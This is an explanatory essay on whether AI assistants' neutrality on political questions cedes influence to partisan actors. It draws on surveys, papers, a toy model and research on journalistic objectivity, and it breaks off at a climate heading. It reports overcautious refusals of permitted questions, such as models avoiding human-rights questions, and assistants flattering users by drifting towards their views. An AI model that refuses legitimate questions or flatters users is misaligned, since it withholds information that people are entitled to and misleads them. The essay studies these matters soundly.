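# Does AI neutrality on contested questions cede influence to partisan actors?

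## What the question asks, and the ways an assistant can answer

An AI assistant is a consumer product, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on vast collections of it. Hundreds of millions of people use assistants, and some ask them political and moral questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, whom to vote for, or whether a story about a candidate is true. Developers often describe their assistants as neutral or balanced on such questions, and some have published rules to that effect. Critics object that when an assistant stays out of an argument, campaigns, lobbies and states with a stake in it keep trying to persuade people, so neutrality cedes influence to them. Some critics also argue that neutrality is impossible. Defenders reply that a product that talks privately with so many people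 should not steer their views.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a user asks whether their state should abolish the death penalty. The assistant might give a *refusal*, saying that it cannot discuss the subject, or a *balanced answer*, which sets out the main positions and endorses none of them. A balanced answer might say that opponents fear the execution of innocent people and deny that the state has the right to kill, that supporters believe some murders deserve death, and that thoughtful people disagree.

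In a *weight-of-evidence summary*, the assistant describes the same dispute but also tells the user where most of the research or expert opinion lies. It might say, for example, that researchers have not shown that executions deter murder better than long prison terms do, or that capital cases usually cost a state more than cases in which prosecutors seek life imprisonment. The assistant leaves the verdict to the user. The same approach in journalism is called *weight-of-evidence reporting*.

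With a *calibrated stance*, the assistant takes a position, with confidence that matches the strength of the evidence. It might say that it leans towards abolishing the death penalty, that it is nearly certain courts will sometimes condemn an innocent person, and that it is only fairly confident executions add little deterrence. It might add that someone who cares more about retribution could accept both claims and still favour the death penalty.

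Refusals and balanced answers are both forms of *abstention*, since the assistant takes no position in either, but only a balanced answer gives the user arguments to consider. A weight-of-evidence summary is a partial abstention, in which the assistant commits to the facts but withholds a verdict. Researchers classify these answers differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) counts an answer that discusses a subject without taking a position as a refusal. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a balanced answer as a separate category, with one short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. A refusal rate from Timoneda's audit therefore includes answers that Stray and colleagues would not call refusals.

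Real conversations don't fit neatly into these categories. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson recalled that an earlier attempt to talk politics had ended with "I can't help you with that." This time the assistant again declined to tell him how to vote, but it offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. The earlier reply was a refusal. The later one was also an abstention, though a much more useful one, and it wasn't quite a balanced answer because it was organised around Johnson's priorities rather than the two parties' arguments.

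### Facts, values and mixtures of the two

How well each way of answering works depends on the kind of question, and the debate about neutrality often fails to distinguish between kinds. Whether the climate is warming is a factual question with a settled answer, although politicians dispute it. Whether immigration lowers the wages of workers who left school early is also a factual question, but competent economists interpret the evidence differently. Whether abortion should be legal depends mostly on values, so two people could agree on every medical fact and still give opposite answers.

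A *settled question* is one that people dispute politically but on which the evidence, or a near-universal moral judgement, favours one answer. A *contested question* is one on which informed people disagree, because the evidence is mixed or because their values differ. Both categories can include questions of fact and questions of value. Timoneda uses abortion and Catalan independence as contested topics, climate change as a topic with ample scientific evidence, and Nazism as a morally settled topic. Whether Nazism was evil is clearly a question of value, yet it is settled. Stray and colleagues restrict their account of neutrality to value-driven policy questions, which would include "do you favor carbon taxes?" but not "is climate change occurring?"

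Giving two sides equal space can be fair on one question and misleading on another. It reflects a real disagreement about abortion, but on whether the climate is warming it creates *false balance* by presenting the sides as closer in support than the evidence warrants.

Many political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, mix facts with values. Whether a rise costs jobs is a factual question with mixed evidence, and the answer probably depends on the size of the rise and on what local employers already pay. Whether the state should raise it also depends on values. Suppose everyone agreed that a particular rise would give a hundred workers an extra dollar an hour and cost two others their jobs. Some people would accept that trade and others would not, and more research on employment could not prove either group wrong. An assistant that treats the whole question as a matter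 of opinion withholds what economists have learned about jobs, while one that treats it all as a matter of evidence assumes a view about whose losses count without saying so. An assistant can answer the two parts separately, though a user who asks "should it go up?" may well want a single reply.

### What calibration can and cannot measure

If an assistant is well calibrated, a idea familiar from weather forecasting, about eight of every ten claims it gives 80 per cent confidence should be true. Ten claims are too few for a real test, since even a perfectly calibrated assistant would score exactly eight only about three times in ten. With a thousand independent claims, its score would seldom fall outside the range of 775 to 825, so a score of 700 would be good evidence of overconfidence.

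A well-calibrated assistant isn't necessarily useful. If half the claims in a set were true and it gave every claim a probability of 50 per cent, it would be perfectly calibrated but help no one. Calibration does, however, make clear what is wrong with false balance. Suppose the evidence supports a claim at 95 per cent, but a balanced answer leaves the user thinking it is a toss-up. Even if the answer states no odds, it misleads the user by in effect conveying 50 per cent confidence, when about 95 of every hundred claims handled this way will turn out to be true.

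None of this carries over directly to pure value judgements. Nobody can collect ten judgements like "the state ought never to execute anyone" and later count how many came true. If there are moral truths, as some philosophers believe, a person's moral confidence could in principle be too high or too low, but people who disagree about the death penalty have no agreed way to measure this. An assistant can calibrate its confidence in the factual claims on which a moral view rests. It can also report how many people hold the view, which is another factual claim, but 70 per cent support for a position does not mean a 70 per cent chance that the position is right. A stance on the death penalty can therefore be calibrated only in part, because it also depends on a value premise, which the assistant can state openly or leave unstated.

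### Influence over conclusions and influence over attention

The criticism of neutrality concerns two kinds of influence. Persuasion changes what people conclude, while *agenda-setting* changes which issues they think are important, whatever they conclude about them.

The term goes back to Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who published *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* in 1972. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what the politicians were saying. They then compared the answers with coverage in the news media those voters used, and found that the problems voters thought most important were those their media covered most. McCombs and Shaw suggested that readers judge how much an issue matters partly from how much information a story contains and where it appears.

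Most comparisons between the ranking of issues in the news and in public opinion have found correlations of 0.5 or more. That is substantial, but a correlation of any size cannot show whether the news influences the public or the reverse, because editors may give space to whatever already worries their readers. Iyengar and colleagues made this point in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982), where they described the evidence up to then as mixed and turned to experiments.

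Agenda-setting, unlike persuasion, can make an issue seem more pressing without changing anyone's position on it. For example, a month of front-page newspaper stories about prisoners wrongly sentenced to death might make readers more concerned about capital punishment without changing their views on abolition. An assistant probably has less of this power than a front page, since the user usually picks the subject, but it has some because the arguments in a balanced answer have to be selected. An answer that covers wrongful convictions and cost but omits the wishes of victims' families may shift what the user weighs, even though it endorses no position.

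### The criticism as a chain of claims

The critics' case has three links, and evidence can bear on each of them:

1. When an assistant abstains, users go without something they would have used.
2. Partisan actors supply it instead.
3. Users end up more influenced by partisans than they would have been if the assistant had taken a position.

A *partisan actor* here is a party, campaign, state, lobby or outlet that produces information in order to advance a side.

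Neutrality may not leave a gap for partisans to fill. A balanced answer, unlike a refusal, withholds only an endorsement, and a user who wanted to know where two candidates stand loses nothing by not hearing which one the assistant prefers. Even if there is a gap, partisans may not fill it, since the user might read a newspaper, ask a sister, or drop the matter.

Partisans have their best opportunity in a *data void*, a search topic with so little reliable material that whoever publishes first supplies the answer. Johnson came close to one when he raised immigration in the West Virginia Senate race. ChatGPT replied that it had found less detailed material on Rachel Fetty Anderson than on the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito, and that it had avoided assigning Anderson her party's generic positions. Several voters told NPR that they rely on chatbots for lower races on the ballot that get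 little news coverage. A bolder assistant would not obviously do better in a data void, since any position it took would have to rest on the same limited material.

The comparison with an assistant that takes positions is the hardest part to test, because nobody can observe the same user under both policies at once. A direct test would randomly assign people to an assistant that abstains or one that takes positions, let them encounter partisan material, and measure their views afterward. The critics' argument depends on this comparison, because neutrality has not ceded influence if users absorb the same amount of partisan material under either policy.

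### How many people ask

How much this question matters in practice depends on how many people ask assistants about politics, and estimates vary widely with what researchers count. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in October 2026. Eight per cent said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, which would be more than 20 million people. Estimates are higher when the question is broader. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 US adults, 56 per cent said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so some 44 per cent do at least occasionally. About a quarter of the whole sample used them to check a claim they had come across.

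British surveys suggest that more people are using AI for political information. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that 9 per cent of 2,499 eligible voters had used chatbots as a source of political information around the general election of July 2024. By the local and devolved elections of May 2026, a poll of 2,005 UK adults for the think tank Demos found that one in five had used an AI service to find out about the vote (Lepper, 2026, *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*; sample size from Opinium, *AI, elections and online misinformation*). Part of the increase may come from a difference in definition, because the Demos poll counted Google's AI Overviews, which appear among ordinary search results, as an AI service.

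Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of people internationally use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, though only 1 per cent call AI their main source. Weekly use is higher among those who place themselves very far to the left (16 per cent) or right (15 per cent), so people who already have firm views are overrepresented in the audience.

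Politics is a small part of what people use assistants for. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) found political content in 3.9 per cent of 4.30 million publicly available conversations from 2023 to 2025, using a broad definition that includes help with a complaint to a government agency. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analysed usage data from Claude's developer, Anthropic, for April and May 2026. Using a narrower definition, it classed about half a per cent of US conversations as political. Neither dataset is representative of all assistant users.

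What people want from these exchanges matters to the critics' case as much as how many take part. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that 76 per cent of those who used chatbots for election information sought candidates' positions and 71 per cent wanted to check something they had heard or read. An assistant can help with both without endorsing anyone. But 40 per cent, or roughly 3 per cent of all US adults, sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. In the Claude data, only 3 per cent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. That figure describes what Claude produced, so it doesn't show how many people wanted advice. An assistant that abstains will give little advice however many people ask for it.

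## The arguments: does taking no side help the stronger side?

The charge that neutrality helps partisans rests on an older claim that someone who stays out of an unequal contest lets the stronger side win. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply this claim to AI in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They define political neutrality as impartiality, or not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it.

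Several of Fisher and colleagues' reasons are conceptual. A policy of neutrality already affirms certain values, such as tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. Standing halfway between left and right doesn't make an assistant neutral, since moderate views are also a political position. Doing nothing implicitly favours the stronger side, a point they take from the philosopher Noriaki Iwasa. Their examples are neutrality about racism in the United States, which can make the problem worse, and neutrality in international conflicts, which often benefits the stronger nation. Their other reasons are technical. The text a model learns from and the people who rate its answers both introduce biases, and because a model generates its answers partly by chance, one that is neutral on average can still favour one side in a particular conversation.

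How much this proves depends on whether neutrality concerns aims or effects. A government is neutral in its aims if it doesn't set out to promote one way of life over another, and neutral in its effects if it leaves every way of life as well placed against its rivals as before. Hardly any law could meet the second standard. Teaching every child to read, for example, may weaken a sect that keeps its members away from books, even if no official considered the sect. The definition that Fisher and colleagues quote from the philosopher John Rawls concerns aims. It says the state should do nothing *intended* to favour one "comprehensive doctrine", meaning a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong. Iwasa's point about inaction concerns effects. It shows that an assistant with neutral aims may leave some sides better placed than others, but it doesn't show that neutrality is impossible.

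Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody can verify either kind of neutrality, because outcomes are uncertain and outsiders can never fully discern a decision-maker's intentions. This seems too pessimistic about software. Some developers publish their instructions to an assistant, and anyone can ask the assistant matching questions about two parties and compare the answers. The comparison can expose a lean, though it can't prove good faith. The paper's conclusion is also milder than its title. Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", so some assistants can be more neutral than others even if none is perfectly neutral.

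### From unequal effects to partisan gains

Suppose a city is about to vote on rent control, and a landlords' association pays for nine advertisements for every one that a tenants' union can afford. A voter who has seen nine from the landlords and one from the tenants asks an AI assistant about the measure. A refusal leaves the ratio at nine to one, as Iwasa's argument would predict. A balanced answer adds one argument for each side, which makes the ratio ten to two and raises the tenants' share from 10 per cent to about 17. In this example the balanced answer helps the weaker side, so the argument about inaction is much stronger against refusals than against balanced answers.

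Even a refusal helps the landlords only compared with some alternative. If the assistant didn't exist, they would have the same lead, unless the voter would have read a newspaper or searched the web instead. A refusal is better for the landlords than the assistant arguing for the tenants, but it is also better for the tenants than the assistant arguing for the landlords. Saying that the refusal *favours* the landlords assumes that the assistant owed the tenants its support, and that needs a separate reason. On a settled question the evidence can supply one, but on a contested question the critic has to argue for the tenants' position first, which turns the dispute into one about rent control.

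The stronger side may be the status quo rather than a partisan actor. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall accepts that neutrality inherently favours the status quo and may hold back new ideas. In a state that has the death penalty, an AI's abstention might therefore make abolition a little less likely, mostly because of inertia. This is a real drawback of neutrality, but it is different from ceding influence to campaigns and lobbies.

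There is also some tension between the critics' complaints that neutrality helps the stronger side and that it creates false balance, which helps a side with a weak case. Both can be true when a side has plenty of money and little evidence, such as an industry group that denies its product causes cancer. If the assistant refuses to discuss the matter, the group's advertising goes unanswered, and if it gives a balanced answer, the group gets equal standing with the researchers. The critics have a strong case here, but the question in this example is settled. Where the evidence is mixed or the dispute is about values, the impossibility argument doesn't favour taking a stance over abstaining, since taking a stance isn't neutral in its effects either.

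### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues propose eight partial substitutes for neutrality rather than concluding that assistants should take sides. Some apply to a single answer, some to an assistant's overall behaviour, and one to the whole market of assistants.

| Level | Approximation | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The assistant declines to respond | Users may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
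| Answer | Avoidance | The assistant offers a related fact without answering | Users may find the reply confusing, or take the fact as an endorsement |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The assistant sets out all reasonable views | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones may look strong |
| Answer | Output transparency | The assistant gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The slant can still influence users |
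| System | Uniform neutrality | The assistant treats all users and comparable topics alike | Answers can't suit the individual, and all of them may share one slant |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The assistant mirrors each user's politics | Users hear less from the other side |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the assistant's known biases | The biases remain |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Assistants with different slants compete | Users may face contradictory answers and some unsafe products |

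An answer that avoids taking a position can still seem to favour one. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, an assistant might reply that schools currently receive 30 per cent. The reply is true and takes no position, but the user could easily read it as approval of the current figure. Reasonable pluralism is roughly the same as the balanced answer. Output transparency is closer to a calibrated stance, but it involves disclosing which way an answer leans rather than how sure the assistant is. Disclosure has limits as a remedy, since Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when the people knew about the bias.

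Reflective neutrality differs from the other forms. It is named after a technique in which therapists repeat a patient's thought back to them. A company whose assistant did this would favour no party overall, but each user would mostly hear agreement. If partisans had already persuaded someone of a falsehood, the assistant would reinforce it, which is worse than a refusal by the critics' standard.

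For system transparency, the paper suggests a "Political Nutrition Label", modelled on food labels. It would separately report an assistant's leanings on economic questions, social questions and the establishment, and list likely sources of bias, such as the training data and the make-up of the development team. The paper leaves open who would write the label.

American newspapers once offered readers a range of political slants. Hall, drawing on work by the economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, notes that almost 90 per cent of urban dailies that covered politics in 1870 openly declared a party affiliation. Readers could allow for a paper's slant or buy a rival. Fisher and colleagues judged in 2025 that AI assistants did not yet offer such a choice, because most models leaned liberal.

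An approximation of neutrality can work at one level and fail at another. An openly conservative assistant isn't neutral in its answers, but it might make a mostly liberal market more balanced. So the case for keeping any one assistant neutral probably depends on how many others people use. It is strong if three companies answer most questions, and weaker if thirty do and each is open about its slant.

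### The case for holding back

Concentration matters because it can leave errors uncorrected. If a hundred newspapers are each wrong on one question in ten, and their mistakes are independent, then about ten will be wrong on any given question and the other ninety can correct them. If everyone relies instead on a single assistant with the same error rate, average accuracy is the same, but on one question in ten the whole audience gets the same wrong answer and has no rival source to expose it. Real newspapers copy one another and real people use more than one source, so the actual difference is smaller, but it seems to run in the same direction.

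An assistant's errors are also spread unevenly across questions. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi explain that training a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations. Such a model does worse on problems that small groups raise, on people poorly represented in its training text and on anything new, and it may give no sign that its performance has dropped. An obscure local dispute fits that description better than a famous national one. Users also have few other sources on such disputes, so they would most value a firm answer there.

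Abstention reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. If an assistant leaves the same argument out of every balanced answer on rent control, all its users miss it. But a user who gets two sides of an argument has more to help them resist a mistake than one who gets only a verdict.

Defenders of neutrality also worry about who would choose an AI's positions. Hall points out that, without agreed ways to measure bias, technology executives decide the ideological direction of their models, and he wants neither them nor governments to impose a worldview. Others would also have reason to seek control of an assistant that tells hundreds of millions of people what to think about a tax, and more reason as people came to trust it. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026), by the economist Lionel Page, describes a hopeful scenario, in which citizens use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and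 the politicians' own past statements, and another that resembles Orwell's *1984*.

A rule against taking positions offers some protection against interference by an assistant's owner, because outsiders can easily see when the rule is broken, for instance if the assistant starts to recommend a candidate. An assistant that already takes positions on hundreds of questions is harder to check, since a changed verdict could reflect new evidence, a routine update or an instruction from the owner. But an owner can still drop the rule, or slant the choice of arguments in a balanced answer. Elon Musk has already pushed through hasty changes to Grok.

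Commercial pressure may limit such interference. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) argues that law firms and banks pay for models that reason well, and that developers find it hard to add political bias without damaging the product. This probably restrains crude interference, but a law firm that uses an assistant to review contracts would be unlikely to notice if the assistant gave slanted answers about one ballot measure.

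The remaining objection is about users. Fisher and colleagues have doubts about neutrality, but they list respect for people's autonomy and the difficulty of knowing which view is best among the reasons to want it. People who feel that a product is steering them may also stop listening or go elsewhere. If they do, taking a stance would send them towards the partisans it was supposed to displace. It isn't obvious that they would leave, because the same paper cites evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. A stance might therefore please the users who already agree with it and drive away those it was meant to inform.

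### Neutral on values, firm on settled facts

Hall proposes that when the evidence is mixed or a question depends on competing values, an assistant should lay out the trade-offs, describe the main perspectives and say how uncertain it is. It should describe each perspective well enough to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", meaning that supporters of that view couldn't tell the description from one of their own. When the evidence is overwhelming, the assistant should say so.

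Hall's example of neutrality carried too far is from February 2024, when a user asked Google's assistant Gemini who had harmed society more, Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler. Gemini replied that both were bad and left the answer to each individual. Google quickly fixed the problem, but Hall takes the episode as a sign that it is generally hard to build models that recognise what kind of question they are facing.

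A rule that separates facts from values needs some care, because some moral questions are settled. Gemini's reply could be defended under a rule of neutrality on all values, since "mass murder is worse than an annoying joke" is a value judgement. The workable distinction is between settled and contested questions.

Models have made mistakes on both sides of that line. Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they thought deserved direct answers, and put them to four models that were current in early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave direct answers 64.6 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated most of the questions as open, listing several viewpoints in 68.8 per cent of its answers and avoiding the question in another 16.7 per cent. DeepSeek's R1 made the opposite error on contested political questions, taking a side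 without disclosing its slant about a fifth of the time. The figures are rough, because GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with human checkers on only 75 per cent of a small sample. The researchers also chose the desired responses themselves.

Hall concedes that deciding when evidence is settled is "enormously difficult". He asks developers to document when a model defaults to neutrality, when it asserts a conclusion and how they checked both, and he wants outside organisations to verify this without dictating the answers. (He discloses paid advisory work for Meta, which develops AI models, on unrelated matters.) His proposal would expose disputes over which questions count as settled, but it wouldn't end them. If assistants speak firmly only on settled questions, a lobby with a weak case has much to gain from making its question look contested, and a movement with a popular moral cause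 benefits from having the matter declared settled.

### Whether assistants already favour experts

The debate so far assumes that a neutral assistant leaves a gap. The philosopher Dan Williams disputes something close to this in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (3 March 2026). He argues that social media shifted influence from experts and established gatekeepers to popular beliefs, including conspiracy theories and quack science, and that assistants are already shifting some of it back towards experts. He calls this effect "technocratising", a word that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to the essay.

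Roper (2026) reports in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* that Williams's explanation is partly commercial. Williams thinks companies hoping to sell expert-level intelligence have little reason to build partisan or unreliable systems, and that false or dangerous answers would expose them to legal and reputational risks. The rest of his explanation concerns how assistants talk to people. An assistant can answer a person's particular doubts about vaccines for as long as the person likes without becoming impatient. Human experts often come across as condescending, and admitting an error to one can feel like a loss of status, which is less of a threat in a private conversation with a machine. Williams builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews, who describes assistants as a "converging" technology because they bring people's pictures of reality closer together.

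If Williams is right, the critics' case is much weaker on factual questions. An assistant can decline to say which party deserves a vote and still tell the user that vaccines don't cause autism, so neutrality would leave partisans less of a gap to fill than the word suggests. Vox offers some support, describing a study of more than 1.6 million requests in which X users asked Grok or Perplexity, another assistant, to check a claim. The two assistants agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a small fraction. Vox also reports that Grok contradicted its owner, Musk, who had claimed that Renée Good, a Minnesota woman whom an immigration agent killed in January 2026, had tried to run people over. When a user asked Grok whether the video supported this, its reply agreed with mainstream news reports.

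Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and bases it mainly on his own use of assistants, according to the news site Hvylya. He expects an effect only "at the margin", Hvylya reports, and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism far more than any change in the flow of information.

John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to test the idea later that month. He used language models to simulate users discussing politics with the main assistants, and reported that all the assistants nudged people away from extreme positions. James Rosen-Birch, writing in *UnHerd* (2026), objects to the method. He says Burn-Murdoch estimated a user's final opinion as a weighted average of the user's starting position (80 per cent) and the assistant's answer (20 per cent). Burn-Murdoch justified the weights with a study in which models were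 instructed to persuade people, which is not how assistants normally behave.

The arithmetic supports this objection. If two users start at 0 and 10 on a ten-point scale and the assistant answers both at 6, the weighted average moves them to 1.2 and 9.2, so the distance between them falls from 10 points to 8. If the assistant takes the extreme position of 10 instead, the users end at 2 and 10, which are also 8 points apart. Under this formula, users who get the same answer always converge, whatever the answer is. If the assistant flatters each user by repeating their own view, they don't converge. The simulation can show where assistants stand and how much their answers vary from user to user, but it can't measure how far real people move.

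Flattery is a serious problem for Williams's thesis too. Vox notes that assistants often drift towards a user's outlook over long conversations, and that a company that depends on engagement might encourage this. It also warns that assistants could take revenue from news organisations, weakening the institutions they rely on. An assistant that favours expert opinion wouldn't help much if there were fewer reporters to establish the facts.

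Other critics accept that assistants favour expert opinion but object to the result. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on a left-wing British blog, argues that praise for "moderate" answers disguises how views outside the political centre are marginalised. It points out that some fringe opinions turn out to be correct and that expert opinion is sometimes wrong. It adds that in Burn-Murdoch's own results Grok leaned centre-right and its main rivals centre-left, much as one might expect from their owners. Roper similarly complains that control has merely passed from media owners to AI companies with even less interest in challenging the powerful. On this view, neutrality still favours the stronger side, but that side is the establishment, and the assistant helps it by sounding reasonable. The complaint is strongest where commentators present a centrist policy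 as if it followed from the facts, and weak where the "heterodox" view is a false factual claim, such as that vaccines cause autism.

Lionel Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, argues that AI will reduce the market power of experts. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and answered doubters by citing his credentials. Page's prediction is compatible with Williams's, although the two seem opposed. A patient with an assistant could learn what most researchers think and so stop deferring to one overconfident doctor. Expert consensus would gain influence while individual experts lost some. It remains unclear whether this is happening on a large scale. Kotran (2026) gives the verdict "Definitely maybe" in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*

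### A worked example

A simple model helps show which of these disagreements matter most. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study. It uses a 100-point scale to measure opinion on a factual question that has a *warranted view*, meaning the one the evidence favours.

A stance moves users by *s* points. It moves them towards the warranted view with probability *q* and away from it otherwise, so the average gain is *sq* − *s*(1 − *q*), or *s*(2*q* − 1). Abstention is assumed to move nobody directly. Afterwards some users go on to other sources: a share *r* after abstention and a share *r′* after a stance. Of these, a share *k* reach partisan material, which moves them *d* points. Some of that material pushes towards the warranted view and some against it. The net tilt against it is *b*, so *b* is 0 when the two kinds cancel out and 1 when all of it misleads. Partisans therefore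 cost users *rkbd* points on average after abstention and *r′kbd* after a stance. The advantage of a stance over abstention is

*s*(2*q* − 1) + (*r* − *r′*)*kbd*.

The first term measures the reliability of the stance, and the second measures the influence that abstention cedes to partisans. With *s* = 3, *q* = 0.9, *r* = 0.3, *r′* = 0.2, *k* = 0.4, *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 5, the first term is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 points and the second is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.1. The table shows what happens when some of the values change.

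| Case | Reliability | Ceded influence | Advantage of a stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values (*q* = 0.9) | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Less reliable stance (*q* = 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| No better than a coin toss (*q* = 0.5) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| More often wrong than right (*q* = 0.4) | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Users resent the stance and leave (*r′* = 0.4) | 2.4 | −0.1 | 2.3 |
| Worst case for abstention (*r′* = 0, *k* = 1, *b* = 1) | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

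In this example, ceded influence is small because it is the product of several fractions. The stance reaches every user, but it keeps only one in ten from looking elsewhere, and only four in ten of those would have met partisan material. The main reason to take a stance is therefore that the assistant is usually right, and preventing partisan influence adds little. Reliability would have to fall to about 52 per cent before the benefit of the stance itself was as small as ceded influence. Even if abstention sent three users in ten to material that always misled them, ceded influence would still be smaller than the benefit of a stance that is right nine times in ten.

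Real effects may be smaller than the example assumes. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, contrasts strong persuasion in studies with a lack of evidence for it elsewhere. But if *s* and *d* are both too high by the same proportion, both terms shrink together and the result of the comparison stays the same. The result would change if partisan material moved people far more than an assistant does, or if an assistant taking a stance did much more to keep people from looking for that material.

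The averages hide the danger of shared errors. An assistant with *q* = 0.5 appears to do slightly better than abstention, yet on half of all questions it moves its whole audience three points the wrong way. Calibration would limit the damage if users were moved less by an assistant that said it was unsure. Capture by an owner is harder to guard against. If an owner slanted the answers on some questions so that *q* fell to 0.2 there, the stance policy would still do better than abstention on average until those questions made up about 60 per cent of the total. But an owner would presumably slant the few that mattered most.

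On contested questions of value, there is no agreement on which view is warranted, so *q* and *b* are undefined and the calculation can't be done. Calibration fails for the same reason. One could still measure how far a stance shifted people's views, but not whether it shifted them in the right direction.

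## Studies of news coverage: objectivity norms and false balance

Newspapers and broadcasters had to choose between balance and judgement long before AI assistants did, and researchers have studied the results for decades. Their work tests one part of the critics' case, the claim that an outlet that avoids taking sides gives partisan actors space they would otherwise lack.

### Objectivity as a routine

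The open partisanship of the nineteenth-century American press faded slowly. Jack Fuller writes in *News Values* that most newspapers propagandised on nearly every page until well into the twentieth century. In the 1920s reformers proposed objectivity as a remedy. Richard Streckfuss (1990) argues that these reformers believed journalists could not be objective, and wanted to compensate by holding journalism to the rigours of scientific method.

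Newsrooms often adopted a less demanding routine. The classic account is a 1972 article by the sociologist Gaye Tuchman, translated into Spanish as *La objetividad como ritual estratégico*. Tuchman describes objectivity as a "strategic ritual". She argues that reporters, who work to deadlines and fear libel suits and reprimands from their superiors, protect themselves by following procedures they can point to afterwards, such as quoting other people instead of offering an opinion.

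*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) cites earlier work by Dunwoody and Peters, who called balance "a surrogate for validity checks." Suppose, for example, that a senator announces that a dam is about to fail, and a reporter with no engineering training has two hours to write the story. The reporter can't check the claim but can phone the dam's builder, who says it is safe, and print both statements. If anyone complains, the reporter can answer that the story quoted both sides, even though readers still don't know whether the dam is safe.

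An interested party can exploit the routine of quoting a second speaker because that speaker only has to be available, quotable and respectable enough to print, whether or not they are right.

### Who decides what counts as a debate

Journalists don't balance every disagreement. In *The Uncensored War*, a 1986 book about reporting on Vietnam, the press scholar Daniel Hallin sorted political views into three spheres, which the press critic Jay Rosen (2009) tells readers to draw as a doughnut. The hole is the sphere of consensus, where journalists treat a view as common ground and see no need to quote an opponent. The ring is the sphere of legitimate debate, where they balance opposing views. Outside the ring is the sphere of deviance, which contains views that journalists ignore or treat as unworthy of a hearing. A view's sphere needn't match the evidence for it. Journalists may balance a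 false claim because prominent people make it, or ignore a reasonable one that nobody prominent supports.

In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed that journalists "index" the range of views in news and editorials to the range that government officials and legislators express. He tested this hypothesis on *New York Times* coverage of US funding for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Two coders read summaries of 2,148 articles and editorials from January 1983 to October 1986 and recorded who voiced an opinion on the policy and whether it was for or against. Of 889 opinions in the news stories, 604 came from the US government and 139 from Americans outside it.

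The hardest test came in June 1986, when the House of Representatives, which had resisted military aid to the contras for years, approved it after a White House campaign that accused vulnerable members of being soft on communism. Congressional opposition fell from 19 per cent of all the opinions in the *Times* to 5 per cent. Opposition on the paper's opinion pages also dropped to the bottom of its earlier range, although public opposition averaged almost 60 per cent in Harris polls over the period. Across the 17 periods into which Bennett divided the story, opposition in Congress and opposition on the opinion pages correlated at 0.63 on one measure and 0.76 on another.

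Seventeen periods is a small sample, and Bennett measured opposition in Congress by what the *Times* reported of it. If editors had lost interest in opponents who were still speaking, both figures would have fallen together. Other cases fit the hypothesis less well. In television coverage of the 1990–91 Gulf crisis, for instance, sources outside the American government supplied more of the criticism than officials did. But if the hypothesis is even roughly right, a balanced story passes on the influence of whoever sets the range of official debate. If an AI assistant's developer took "the main positions" to mean those of the two main parties, its balanced answers would do the same, leaving out any view that most of the public held but neither party championed.

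### Climate change

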